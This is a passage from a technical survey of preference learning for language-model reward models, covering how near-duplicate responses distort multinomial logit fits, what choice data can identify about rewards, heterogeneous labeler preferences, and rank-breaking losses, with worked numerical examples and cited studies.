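The fitted rewards imply that B would beat A in 67% of direct comparisons, but the true rate is 50%. With three versions of A on a slate of four, the error is ln 3, or 1.10, and the implied win rate is 75%.

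The problem comes from treating the errors of similar responses as independent. The model draws separate errors for A and A′, so the idea they share gets two chances to be overestimated. But a person who misjudges A will misjudge A′ in the same way. The Gumbel shape is not the cause, because with any independent, identically distributed noise, three equally good responses would each win a third of the time by symmetry.

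Training a policy on these rewards can enlarge the error. Suppose the reference policy writes a version of A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, the same proportions as in the slate. With a penalty of β = 1, the trained policy writes B half the time. With β = 0.25, it writes B 89% of the time, even though people like A and B equally.

How often this happens depends on where the slates come from. Usually all K responses are sampled from one policy, which makes repeats likely. If a policy gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another kind 20%, then 44% of slates of four contain both kinds in unequal numbers. Another 15% contain two of each, which causes no problem, and the remaining 41% contain only one kind. The problem can't arise on a slate of two, because a mixed pair always has one of each, but a mixed slate of three always has unequal numbers.

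Language models often give similar responses to the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 20 responses from each of 42 models for 150 prompts (30 queries in several wordings) and compared the responses' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. Responses to the same wording were very similar, and average similarity was only 0.04 lower between responses to different wordings of a query. But a labeler may still prefer one of two responses with similar embeddings, since two proofs can share nearly every word when only one of them is right. The frequency of true near-copies on labelers' slates probably varies a lot by task and should be highest for short factual questions.

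### Concise and informative answers

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, tested the effect in an experiment with a prompt asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The older model, GPT-3.5, tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 tended to add information, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers. With probability 0.7, the researchers told it to choose as someone trying to learn more, which usually led it to pick a GPT-4 answer. Otherwise, they told it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, which usually favoured GPT-3.5.

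The experiment compared two formats, with 800 training slates in each. One had a single answer each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated labelers picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats, so the extra answers divided GPT-4's share of the choices without increasing it.

The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset with the MNL loss and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices correctly and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The model trained on slates of four predicted fewer than half correctly and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

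The near-copy arithmetic predicts this. Three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the picks get about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The fit should therefore put GPT-3.5 ahead by ln(0.30/0.233), or 0.25. The reversal was narrow, because GPT-4 supplied 75% of the responses on each slate and its answers would have kept the higher reward with more than 75% of the picks. At 80%, the order would have been right, but the gap would have been 0.29 instead of 1.39.

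The published results are for one prompt, though Xu and colleagues report similar behavior on others. The labelers were simulated, and in every slate of four, the repeated responses were of the popular kind. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it causes problems in practice.

Their theoretical result comes closer to ordinary practice, because the slates in it are random samples from the policy. There are two kinds of response and two kinds of person, and each person likes one kind and is indifferent within it. Let ζ be the probability that the policy writes the first kind. With K ≥ 3 and unlimited data, the fitted rewards favour the second kind whenever the share of people who prefer the first is below

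$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{K}}{1-\zeta^{K}-(1-\zeta)^{K}}$$

This is the average share of the first kind on slates that contain both. If the two rewards were equal, the model would predict that the first kind wins that often. When it wins less often, the fit lowers its reward, even if a majority of people prefer it.

| Responses on the slate | Support the first kind needs, if the policy writes it 80% of the time |
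|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

The more often a policy already writes the popular kind of response, the larger the share of people who must prefer that kind for it to keep its higher reward. In simulations where 60% of people preferred the popular kind and the policy initially wrote it 80% of the time, training on large datasets of pairs led the policy to write the popular kind almost always, while training on larger slates led it to write the other kind.

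That "almost always" depends partly on how Xu and colleagues scale the reward. They multiply it by the number of choices in the dataset, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy matters less as data accumulate. For slates of four, the fitted reward gap in this example is only 0.30. With a fixed penalty of β = 1, the share of responses of the first kind would fall from 80% to 75%. With β = 0.1, it would fall to 17%. Direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the choices without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

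Two other methods in the paper, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail even on pairs. They treat the log-probability of a text as its reward, so an idea's total probability grows with the number of ways to word it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has ten wordings. If the rival idea also has ten, inclusive learning gives the popular idea 60% of the probability, as intended. If the rival has 100, the popular idea gets only 13%. Long answers can be reworded in more ways than short ones, so these methods should drift towards longer answers.

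### Whether splitting into pairs helps

Xu and colleagues do not test a remedy. They leave better algorithms to future work and suggest that converting a choice from a large slate into several pairwise choices might be more robust.

Splitting a single choice into pairs doesn't change the odds. In the example with A, A′ and B, the person picks B half the time, which is recorded as "B beats A", and picks A a quarter of the time, which is recorded as "A beats B". The odds of B over A are still two to one because a single choice doesn't record the comparisons where the person picked A′ and would also have preferred A to B.

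With ranking feedback, someone who prefers A's idea will rank both versions of it above B, and someone who prefers B will rank both below B. The outcome then depends on how the developer uses the rankings.

| Feedback and method | Fitted reward of B minus that of A (truth: 0) |
|---|---|
| Single choice, MNL loss | +0.69 |
| Single choice, split into pairs | +0.69 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce loss | −0.25 |
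| Full ranking, split into pairs | 0 |

The Plackett-Luce model errs in the other direction because it treats the second pick as independent of the first. When A is picked first, the model counts A′ beating B as further evidence against B, even though that result follows from the first pick.

A developer can also remove near-copies before anyone sees the slate, or give them less weight afterwards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give them less weight in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, but for a different reason. They prove that near-copies can shift the fitted rewards even when every slate is a pair, because labelers differ in taste and the copies change which responses each response is compared with.

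The proposed fix represents each response as a point in a feature space and weights it by the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the data. A new response close to an existing one takes most of its weight from that neighbour and hardly affects the other weights, so the fitted rewards change very little.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of labeler who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art did. With the weights, the averages stayed about the same when near-copies were added. The researchers note that the case study doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. The method relies on the distance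 between embeddings to reflect how similar the responses are, and on the reward changing smoothly with that distance.

### A different property with the same name

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* builds on a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when the data cover all pairs equally, the standard fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others. This is essentially the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The Borda count violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but in the economist Kenneth Arrow's sense of the phrase.

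Luce's property concerns choice probabilities on different slates. Arrow's applies to procedures that combine many people's rankings, and requires that the combined ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested Arrow's property on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, asked to name a favourite colour. Two-fifths of their simulated voters ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the rest ranked them blue, red, green. The researchers generated 2,048 pairwise comparisons, each from a randomly drawn voter and pair of colours, then fitted a reward model and trained the language model against it.

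When red and blue were the only options, the policy learned to answer blue, which 60% of voters prefer to red. With green as a third option, it answered red almost every time, even though voters' preferences between red and blue had not changed and they never saw more than two colours at once.

The average win rates explain the switch. Red beats green every time and blue 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. Blue beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives red a reward about 0.3 higher than blue's. The gap is small, but the penalty for leaving the reference policy was set to zero, so the policy shifted entirely to red. With a substantial penalty, it would have shifted only partly.

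The fitted reward model, like every Bradley-Terry model, satisfies Luce's version of IIA exactly, but the procedure as a whole violates Arrow's version. Xu and colleagues' objection that preference training assumes IIA is therefore compatible with Maura-Rivero and colleagues' objection that it lacks IIA.

As an alternative, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. If one response beats every other by majority vote, it gets all the probability. A policy trained to approximate a maximal lottery answered blue nearly every time, with or without green.

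Such training needs a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, rather than one that assigns each response a reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a preference model depends far less than a reward model on which responses were in the training data, and that it wouldn't depend on them at all with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

People could disagree about whether blue is the better answer. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two-fifths of voters put blue last. A developer who wants answers that few people dislike might prefer the Borda result and accept the violation.

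### Models that relax constant odds

Nested logit groups similar responses into nests and lets the errors within a nest be correlated. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how distinct the responses in a nest are. The person picks a nest m with probability proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{j\in m}\exp(r_j/\lambda)\Big)^{\lambda}$$

and then picks within it by the MNL rule with temperature λ. Put A and A′ in one nest and B in another. With λ = 1 this is the ordinary model, and B wins a third of the time. With λ = 0.5 it wins 41%, and as λ approaches 0 it wins half, as it should. The formula stays simple, but someone has to define the nests. A transport planner can do it once, with the buses in one nest and the trains in another. A developer would have to group new responses for every prompt, and the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex even with linear rewards.

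Probit doesn't keep the odds constant either, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes. Independent normal errors don't solve the problem of near-copies, since A, A′ and B still get a third each, but correlated errors help. If the errors of A and A′ have a correlation of 0.9, B wins 45% of the time. Probit is harder to compute, though, and a slate of four has six correlations that the developer must estimate or derive from the texts.

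Context-dependent models go further and let a response's reward depend on the rest of the slate. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, for instance, lets the weight on each feature shift with the slate's average features. This can represent effects beyond near-copies, such as a mediocre response that makes a similar but better one look good. The price is a table of interactions between features. For a reward model with 4,096 features, the table has about 17 million entries. There is a conceptual cost too. A deployed chatbot usually gives one answer, with no slate around it, and if the reward depends on the slate, the developer must decide which slate to imagine when training the policy. (Ranking models of the Mallows type avoid rewards altogether and measure how far each ranking is from a central one.)

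A learner can sometimes find the best option without assuming IIA or a replacement model. *Choice Bandits*, by Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal, studies a learner who repeatedly shows small slates to find the best option. It assumes only that one option is the most likely pick on every slate that contains it. Every model with independent, identically distributed noise and a unique highest reward meets this condition, including MNL and the simple form of probit. Under this condition, the paper's algorithm finds the best option, and its cumulative regret from showing inferior options grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

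Near-copies can break even this weaker assumption. Suppose 60% of people like one idea and 40% like another. If a slate has two versions of the popular idea, they split its support and win 30% each, while the rival wins 40%. In a pair, either version would beat the rival 60% to 40%, so no response is the favourite on every slate.

### Whether the approximation is good enough

The case for keeping the logit model is strongest for slates of two, where near-copies can't split the vote and the choice of noise distribution hardly matters. Yellott discusses a large set of pairwise choices, collected by Dawkins in 1969, that Luce's axiom, normal noise and Dawkins's own threshold model fit about equally well. The reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on pairs also put the responses in the right order. Since most preference data are pairs, vote splitting doesn't arise in most preference training,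 though the problem that Procaccia and colleagues found still can.

Pairwise comparisons are weak evidence about independence of irrelevant alternatives in larger slates, because they can't show how a third response affects the preference between the other two. A direct test has to vary the slate. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes such a test for language models that act as judges. The judge sees A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B kept in the same positions, and the researcher looks for cases where the preference between A and B flips.

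Such a test needs a baseline, because a judge who obeys the MNL model will also sometimes reverse the order of the chilli and the soup at random. Given their rewards and fresh noise each time, the order would change in 47% of repetitions. To detect a violation, the researcher also has to show the same slate twice and check whether swapping the third response causes more reversals than repetition does. A violation that changes the odds but not the order takes many repetitions to detect.

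Until a developer has tested their own labelers this way, the logit model is a reasonable working assumption for pairs and for slates of clearly different responses, but a poor one for single choices from four or eight unfiltered samples of the same policy. The easiest safeguard is to remove near-copies before labelers see the slate, which also spares them from reading the same answer twice.

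## What choices can and cannot reveal about rewards

Even with enough choices to know every choice probability exactly, a developer might not know the rewards, because different sets of rewards can produce the same probabilities. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. What a developer can identify from choices depends on whether the choosers share one set of rewards.

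### The level and the unit of reward

Start with one chooser, or many who share the same rewards, and add a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt. This multiplies every weight by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(r_i+c)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j+c)}=\frac{\exp(c)\exp(r_i)}{\exp(c)\sum_j\exp(r_j)}=P(i)$$

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices identify only the differences between rewards. The four dinner suggestions, for example, have the same choice probabilities with rewards of 101, 100.5, 100 and 99 as with 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. The constant can even vary at random from one occasion to the next, as Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. If a labeler likes every response better after lunch by the same amount, the choice data will not show it.

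The constant can also differ between prompts, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives a dinner suggestion a score of 3 and a piece of code a score of 1, the choices are not evidence that the dinner suggestion is the better answer. This is harmless for training a policy, because the best policy's probabilities are rescaled separately for each prompt, which removes the constant. But it matters if a developer wants a chatbot to decline whenever its best answer scores below some threshold.

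A "none of these" option, like the null item in recommender systems, would fix the level of the rewards. If its reward is set to 0, people choose it with probability 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the other options' weights. For the dinner slate, raising all four rewards by 1 would lower this probability from 15% to 6%, and lowering them by 1 would raise it to 32%. A reward of 0 then corresponds to the labeler's standard for an acceptable answer. That standard may vary by prompt, since people may accept a mediocre dinner suggestion but reject an equally mediocre answer about drug doses, so rewards for different prompts still needn't be on a common scale.

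The unit of reward is arbitrary too, since only the ratio of reward to temperature affects choices. This matters when comparing labelers. Suppose one labeler picks the chilli over the soup 62% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time. The fitted gap is twice as large for the second labeler, who may care twice as much about the difference or may be half as noisy. If the two share the same rewards, their choices identify the ratio of their temperatures. If their rewards may also differ, we can't tell from their choices which explanation is right, and a developer who wants to average rewards over people has to make an assumption about how strongly each person feels.

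### Links between slates

Even differences are identified only between responses that the slates connect. Suppose labelers see A with B, or C with D, and never any other combination. A wins 73% of its comparisons and so does C. All of these rewards fit the data perfectly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D far better | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| A and B far better | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

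A single further slate, seen by enough people, settles the matter if it contains one response from each group. More generally, draw a line between every two responses that have shared a slate. The choices identify all the rewards, up to one constant, if the lines join every response to every other, directly or through intermediate responses. Thirteen responses need at least twelve pairs, or four slates of four that overlap by one response. (A long chain of slates measures the gap between its ends less precisely than a direct comparison would, but with unlimited data it still determines the gap.)

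In preference training, a slate never mixes responses to different prompts, so no choice links the responses to one prompt with those to another. This also explains why each prompt has its own constant. A response also typically appears on only one slate, so only the reward model's shared parameters link the slates.

The linear reward in the earlier dinner example has a weight of 0.5 for suiting the vegetarian and 0.5 for giving quantities and a cost. One slate contains the chilli and the soup, which differ only in the quantities, and the chilli wins 62% of the time. Another contains a mushroom stew and a beef stew, both without quantities, and the mushroom stew also wins 62% of the time. The choices from each slate identify one weight. Together, the two weights imply that the chilli would beat the beef stew 73% of the time, although no one has compared them.

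Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, state the general condition for pairs in terms of a matrix in which each row is the feature difference between the two responses in one comparison. If the matrix has full rank, meaning that the differences cover every direction in the space of weights, the choice probabilities determine the weights uniquely. A model with 4,096 features therefore needs 4,096 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent.

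The condition fails if A and B are in English, C and D are in French, and no slate contains both languages. The weight on French then affects no choice, so the choices again leave the difference in reward between the two groups undetermined. Using features to link slates also assumes that each feature has the same weight for every response. If people care about quantities in a chilli recipe but not in a stew, the prediction for the chilli against the beef stew could be wrong, and choices from the two slates alone would not reveal the error.

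### When people want different things

Choosers may differ in their tastes. Suppose a question has three possible answers: A is one sentence long, B is a paragraph and C is a full page. In one population, people are spread evenly over all six rankings of the answers. In another, half the people prefer shorter answers and rank them A, B, C, while the other half prefer longer ones and rank them C, B, A. Everyone always picks the answer they like best.

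| | Even population | Polarised population |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B beats C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A beats C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A is the first choice of three | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B is the first choice of three | 1/3 | 0 |
| C is the first choice of three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward in both populations, and no amount of anonymous pairwise data would distinguish the populations. A developer might still want to treat them differently, because a chatbot with a short mode and a long mode gives everyone in the polarised population their favourite answer, while any two answers leave a third of the even population without theirs.

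For three responses, pairs and first choices together reveal the whole distribution of rankings. Anyone who prefers B to C either puts B first or puts A above both, so

$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=P(B\succ C)-P(B\text{ is first of three})$$

This gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the even population and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the polarised one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the identity to recover the correlated probit model, where each person's rewards for all the items come from a joint normal distribution, so people who like one item can tend to like, or dislike, certain others. If all the average rewards are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. With three or more items, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations always fit the pairwise choices equally well. Adding first choices from slates of three leaves only one set, apart from the usual shift and scale.

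A chain of overlapping slates is enough to identify shared rewards, but estimating correlations without features requires every pair of items to appear together on slates many times.

The correlations matter more in some datasets than in others. In simulations where all items were equally popular on average and tastes were strongly correlated, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well fitted models could predict a person's preference between two items from their ranking of four others. The model trained on picks from three was right 79% of the time, while probit and logit models trained on pairs did no better than chance. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the probit model again predicted better when trained on picks from three than on pairs. On one version of the Netflix data, its accuracy was 61% with picks from three and 56% with pairs, but a plain logit model, which ignores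 correlations, also reached 61%. Most of what anyone can predict about film preferences comes from some films being more popular than others.

The correlations affected the choice of menu more clearly. For a two-item sushi menu, the logit model gave two kinds of tuna. The probit model trained on choices from sets of three gave one kind of tuna and sea urchin, which divides people sharply and appeals to those who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on this second menu.

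With four responses, first choices no longer always reveal how many people hold each ranking. Suppose half the people in one town rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C. In another town, half rank A, B, D, C and half rank B, A, C, D. Each response is chosen first equally often in both towns on every slate, from pairs to all four, so first choices don't show whether the people who prefer A to B are also the ones who prefer C to D. Recovering that from first choices requires further assumptions about how rewards depend on the features of a response.

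### One pick from three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues make such an assumption. In their analysis each person has their own weights θ, which they apply to known features of the response, and then chooses by the multinomial logit rule. The share of the population that picks response i is an average over people:

$$P(i)=\int \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi_j)}\,f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

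Economists call a logit model whose weights vary across people a mixed logit or random coefficients logit model. Each person's choice probabilities satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but those of the population generally don't. The task is to recover f, the distribution of weights in the population, from one anonymous choice per person.

Pairwise choices cannot distinguish a population that disagrees strongly from one that is indifferent. Suppose half the people have weights θ and the other half have −θ. For any pair, the probability that the first half choose one response equals the probability that the second half choose the other, so the population splits evenly. This is true for any θ, including zero, where everyone is indifferent.

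Opposite preferences that cancel out in a pair may not cancel out when a third response is added. Suppose the responses are identical except that one contains a joke. Half the people give the joke a reward of 3 and the other half give it −3. In a pair, the joke's admirers pick it 95% of the time and its critics 5%, which averages to 50%. On a slate of three, admirers pick it 91% of the time and critics 2%, which averages to 47%, compared with 33% if nobody cared about jokes. The average is above 33% because admirers raise the joke's share by more than a third, while critics can lower it by at most a third.

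The same asymmetry appears in a power series. If a person gives the joke a reward of t, the probability that they pick it is

$$\text{pair: }\tfrac12+\tfrac{t}{4}-\tfrac{t^3}{48}+\dots\qquad \text{three: }\tfrac13+\tfrac{2t}{9}+\tfrac{t^2}{27}-\tfrac{t^3}{81}+\dots$$

Averaging over people replaces t, t² and t³ with their population averages, called moments. The series for pairs has only odd powers after the constant, so the average of t², which measures how widely tastes are spread, has no effect on the data. For slates of three or more, every power appears, so a developer with unlimited data could work out all the moments from how the share changes as the feature becomes slightly stronger or weaker. Under a mild condition, the moments determine the distribution.

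The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues apply comes from econometrics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved that the mixed logit model identifies the distribution of weights. The theorem requires at least three responses on the slate and three further conditions. First, the moments of the distribution must not grow too fast, which rules out some very heavy-tailed distributions but not the normal, uniform or exponential. Second, the features of the responses must vary freely in a region around zero. Third, the responses people see must be independent of their tastes.

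The last two conditions are hard to satisfy with text. Nobody can get a language model to change one of several thousand features slightly while holding the rest fixed. Randomly assigning prompts to paid labelers makes the labelers' tastes independent of the prompts, but users of a public chatbot write their own prompts, and those who want long answers probably ask different questions from those who want short ones.

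One preferred response out of three from each user is enough, without a full ranking. The paper's introduction states this, and the formula in the theorem contains only the probability that a response comes first, although the abstract describes the result in terms of rankings over three or more responses, "even incomplete" ones. The finite-sample guarantee of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, by contrast, is stated in terms of the number of full rankings of three, even though picks from pairs and triples are enough for identification in their model.

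To fit varied preferences, Chidambaram and colleagues assume a small number of hidden types and train one policy for each. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, combines direct preference optimization (DPO) with expectation-maximization, a standard method for data with hidden groups. It first estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, given their choices. If two types are equally common and a person's pick has probability 0.6 under the first type's policy and 0.2 under the second's, the person has a 75% chance of belonging to the first type. A second pick with the same probabilities would raise this to 90%. The algorithm then updates the size of each type, retrains each policy on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps. Another procedure then combines the policies into one that minimizes the worst-off type's loss of reward.

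The most direct test used 990 short descriptions of personality, such as "act wild and crazy", and three simulated personalities. Two were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of users. Each user chose once, from either two or three descriptions. The table gives the share of test choices that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
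|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, picks from two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, picks from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate policies, personalities known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three options helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but they gave only a modest part of the gain that would come from knowing the personalities. Some of the improvement over choices between two options may also come from having more pairwise comparisons, since each choice among three settles two pairs instead of one.

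### Two answers from the same person

Slates of three are necessary only if each person answers once, so the paper's subtitle, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", is too strong. Suppose each person compares A with B and then B with C, and we record the two answers together. Half of the polarised population prefers A to B and B to C, but only a sixth of the even population does. Pairing each person's answers therefore distinguishes the two populations, even though each comparison on its own splits evenly in both.

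Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version of this result. They give each person a set of weights on the features of a response, scale everyone's weights to the same length, and assume that a developer can construct a comparison in any direction of the feature space. One comparison per person then identifies the odd moments of the population, including the average person's weights, but not the even moments, as in the power series for logit choosers. Two comparisons per person also identify the even moments, and therefore the entire distribution, because an even moment is an average of products of two odd terms and each answer supplies one of them.

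Chidambaram and colleagues consider repeated comparisons, but they conclude that the number per person must grow with the number of features. That many are needed to learn each individual's weights, whereas two per person are enough to learn the distribution of weights in the population. A developer could not tell which type a particular user belongs to from two comparisons or from one choice among three responses, so personalising a chatbot still requires more data from each user.

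Ge and colleagues show that a single graded comparison, in which people say whether their preference is strong, can also be enough. Their proof assumes that everyone uses the same threshold for "strong", but real labelers may not.

A developer who has to give everyone the same policy may need only the response with the highest average reward, not the whole distribution, but choices can fail to reveal even that. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 and 30% prefer B to A by 3. B has the higher average reward, by 0.2, but A wins 53% of comparisons. People with a gap of 3 already pick their favourite 95% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. *The Sign Estimator* describes how, in general, standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little when people differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports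 that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and that DPO follows the Borda count instead.

This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who find the response with the highest average reward from one comparison per person. But their result assumes linear rewards and a free choice of comparisons, and they scale everyone's weights to the same length, which rules out differences in overall strength of feeling. With logit choosers and linear rewards, comparing nearly identical responses would help similarly. If the difference between A and B were a tenth as large, the gaps would be 0.1 and 0.3, and A would win only 49.5% of comparisons, so the data would indicate that B has the higher average reward. Such comparisons aren't possible with a fixed set of responses and no usable features.

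Repeating the same comparison is an alternative that needs no features. Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* how often each person must judge the same pair of models on the same task before a developer can rank the models by average reward. If a person picks A with probability p, the gap between their rewards is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

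The term p^k is the probability that A wins the first k comparisons in a row, so opening streaks are enough to estimate the gap. If A wins the first comparison, the score is 1, plus 1/2 if A also wins the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on until the streak ends. If B wins first, its streak is scored the same way with minus signs. Averaged over people, the score approaches the average reward gap as the number of repeats increases. In the example with 70% and 30%, the average score first favours B at the eighth repeat.

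The number of repeats required grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between any two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Most people can answer fewer times if the method stops each person after a random number of comparisons and gives the later terms more weight to compensate. In simulations, this version averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person.

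The multinomial logit model treats a person's repeated answers as independent, but someone who sees the same two texts again may just remember their earlier answer. A developer who wants to rank language models can avoid this by generating new responses each time, but one who wants to learn the reward of a particular text has to show that text again. Many datasets don't include repeated comparisons by the same person anyway. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

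If the same labelers judge hundreds of different pairs, the easiest improvement is to record who gave each answer. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically lack this information. Recording it requires no extra labels and lets a developer study which preferences tend to be held by the same person. Slates of three make more sense when most people answer only once, as when a chatbot asks its users for feedback.

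### What an even split can mean

Repeated answers also help to explain disagreement about a single pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations in which forced choices split evenly between the two responses. Everyone may be choosing inconsistently, people may be firmly divided, or everyone may lack a preference and guess because they have to answer.

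| | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Chooses "no preference" when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choosers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firmly divided people | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices can't separate the three. Asking the same labeler again identifies firm division, just as it separates inattention from differences in taste, but only a "no preference" button detects guessing. Real data will usually be a mixture. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement by coding the answers as +1 and −1 and taking the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. This variance is twice the difference between the first two columns. If two labelers disagree on a pair 45% of the time and one labeler changes their own answer 20% of the time, the variance is 2 × (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to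 1.

When annotators' choices are split, the right remedy depends on the cause. Inconsistent answers from the same annotator call for more labels, firm disagreement between annotators calls for personalisation, and a lack of preference calls for a better question. In simulations where all three situations produced the same overall splits, a rule based only on forced choices did little better than chance at picking the right remedy, while a rule that also used repeated questions and abstentions picked it reliably.

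A "no preference" answer differs from "none of these", since a person may find both responses excellent. Allowing this answer also extends pairwise comparison in a different way from adding a third response to the slate, although the literature calls both "ternary". *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for preferences where a pair can end in a win, a loss or a tie.

People can be undecided between two options without valuing them equally. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a person whose priorities conflict, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting their own family. If this person must choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers, they may have no settled answer, and a forced one could be arbitrary. In simulations, forcing such answers caused large errors on some measures and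 modest ones on others. Letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed, because the report also gives information about how their priorities balance.

Some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. A person may object to an automated rule if its harms fall mostly on one group, but whether they do depends on the rule's decisions in all the other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single cases can fail to reveal such a priority at all, even when the researcher suspects it exists. A longer slate doesn't solve this problem, because all its responses answer the same prompt.

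## Fitting a reward model to slate choices

With a finite set of choices, a developer has to decide which loss to minimise, and there are two common options. The full slate likelihood gives the multinomial logit loss described earlier. Pair splitting, also called rank-breaking, turns each choice into pairwise comparisons and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. For a single choice, it sets the chosen response i against each of the others:

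$$\ell_{\text{pairs}}=\sum_{j\neq i}\log\left(1+\exp(r_j-r_i)\right)$$

Choosing the lentil soup from the dinner slate produces three comparisons, with the soup preferred to the chilli, the chicken and the remarks on prices. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives m(2K − m − 1)/2 as the number of pairs from a ranking of the top m of K responses. That is K − 1 pairs for a single choice and K(K − 1)/2 for a full ranking.

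### Why splitting recovers the rewards

Under the logit model, the odds between two responses are the same in every slate that contains both, so splitting doesn't distort their win rates. The chilli and the soup form a pair only when the person picks one of them, and the chilli wins 62% of those pairs, as it would in a slate of two. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses these constant odds to estimate pairwise win probabilities from the winners of larger slates.

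With unlimited data, the average loss on chilli-soup pairs is smallest when the fitted win rate is 62%, which requires a reward gap of 0.5. The true rewards have the right gap for every pair, so they minimise the total loss. This argument holds only if the odds are constant, which is why splitting a single choice did not correct the error from near-copies.

The two losses can give identical estimates. Suppose many people see the same slate, each response's reward is a free parameter, and n_i people pick response i. The pairwise loss for i and j is smallest when r_i − r_j = log(n_i/n_j). These differences are consistent across pairs, and maximizing the full likelihood gives the same ones. The estimates can differ only when the model can't fit all the differences exactly, as happens when a reward model uses the same parameters to score thousands of responses.

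### When splitting loses precision

Take a linear reward, r_j = θ·φ_j. One choice of response i pushes the weights in the direction

$$\text{full: }\;\phi_i-\sum_{j}p_j\phi_j\qquad\qquad \text{pairs: }\;\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\exp(r_j)}{\exp(r_i)+\exp(r_j)}\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)$$

If all K rewards are equal, every p_j is 1/K and every fraction in the second formula is 1/2. With φ̄ for the slate's average features, the second push becomes

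$$\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}(\phi_i-\phi_j)=\frac12\left(K\phi_i-K\bar\phi\right)=\frac K2\,(\phi_i-\bar\phi)$$

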